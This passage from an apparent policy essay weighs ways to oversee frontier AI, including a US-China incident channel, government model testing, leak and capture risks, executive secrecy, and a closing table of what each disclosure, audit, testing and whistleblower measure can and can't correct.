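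The other side may also refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart on an existing line, but China declined the call. Shoker and colleagues cite one researcher who thought Chinese officials feared being blamed for a mistake, and others who thought the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage.

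Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. A spoken promise is better than none, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

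An incident channel would do little to correct a mistaken estimate of China's progress, because it is meant for accidents, not test scores. Joint testing might do more, but Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do, and even an accurate exchange would not necessarily calm a race.

### What could go wrong

The cost of reporting and testing is the weakest objection. CAISI's budget is tiny by industry standards, and the California law puts most of its duties on very large companies. Delay is a more serious cost, because a developer loses sales while it waits. A compulsory review might also favour the biggest companies, which can most easily afford to wait. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's support for such a review reflects business interests as well as real concern.

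Leaks are a more serious concern. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers had stolen personal records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. A government that collected copies of the most capable models would be an even more attractive target. Testers can avoid much of this risk by using models on the developer's servers. Executive Order 14409 requires safeguards against leaks, but foreign spy agencies will presumably try to get past them.

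The evaluators may also come to serve the companies they evaluate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the government's testing framework before the White House presented it to a wider group, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. Officials needed the three companies' technical advice, but smaller companies had less chance to object. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not seen.

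A company may also be reluctant to share information with a government that could use it against the company. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence, Semiconductors, and the New Politics of Technology* (Lopez, 2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked the decision and found that it was probably retaliation. A developer with that experience might reasonably tell officials no more than the law requires.

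Secrecy seems the most serious problem for people worried about an arms race. Under the June order, the executive branch could know that a widely repeated claim about AI was false and say nothing, as Eisenhower did about Soviet bombers. It could also release only the results that support its policy. Details about exploiting a dangerous model should stay secret, but that doesn't justify hiding which companies took part or whether their models passed. For this reason, Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI. Officials could also give the full results to congressional committees and publish a summary after a model's release, which would let others challenge the administration's account without helping hackers.

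### What each measure can reach

| Measure | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| **State disclosure laws** | Silence about safety policies and the most serious incidents | Silence about break-ins that hurt nobody; exaggerated claims about China |
| **EU information requests** | Missing documents and incomplete answers about models sold in Europe | Most models kept inside the company; ignorance in Washington |
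| **Audits under Illinois law or the accord** | Gaps between what a company promises and what it does | Weak standards; under the accord, findings that stay with the board |
| **AISI and CAISI testing** | Flattering choices of tests and settings | Models that companies don't submit; incidents during training |
| **Executive Order 14409** | Officials' late knowledge of hacking ability | Other dangers; models that developers don't offer; public ignorance |
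| **Embedded evaluators** | Selective accounts of training, internal use and abandoned studies | Anything the contract lets the company withhold |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Concealment that staff know about | Problems that nobody noticed, or that very few people know about |
| **Securities law** | False statements to investors | Most silence; private claims to officials |
| **US-China incident channel** | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Wrong estimates of the other country's capabilities or aims |
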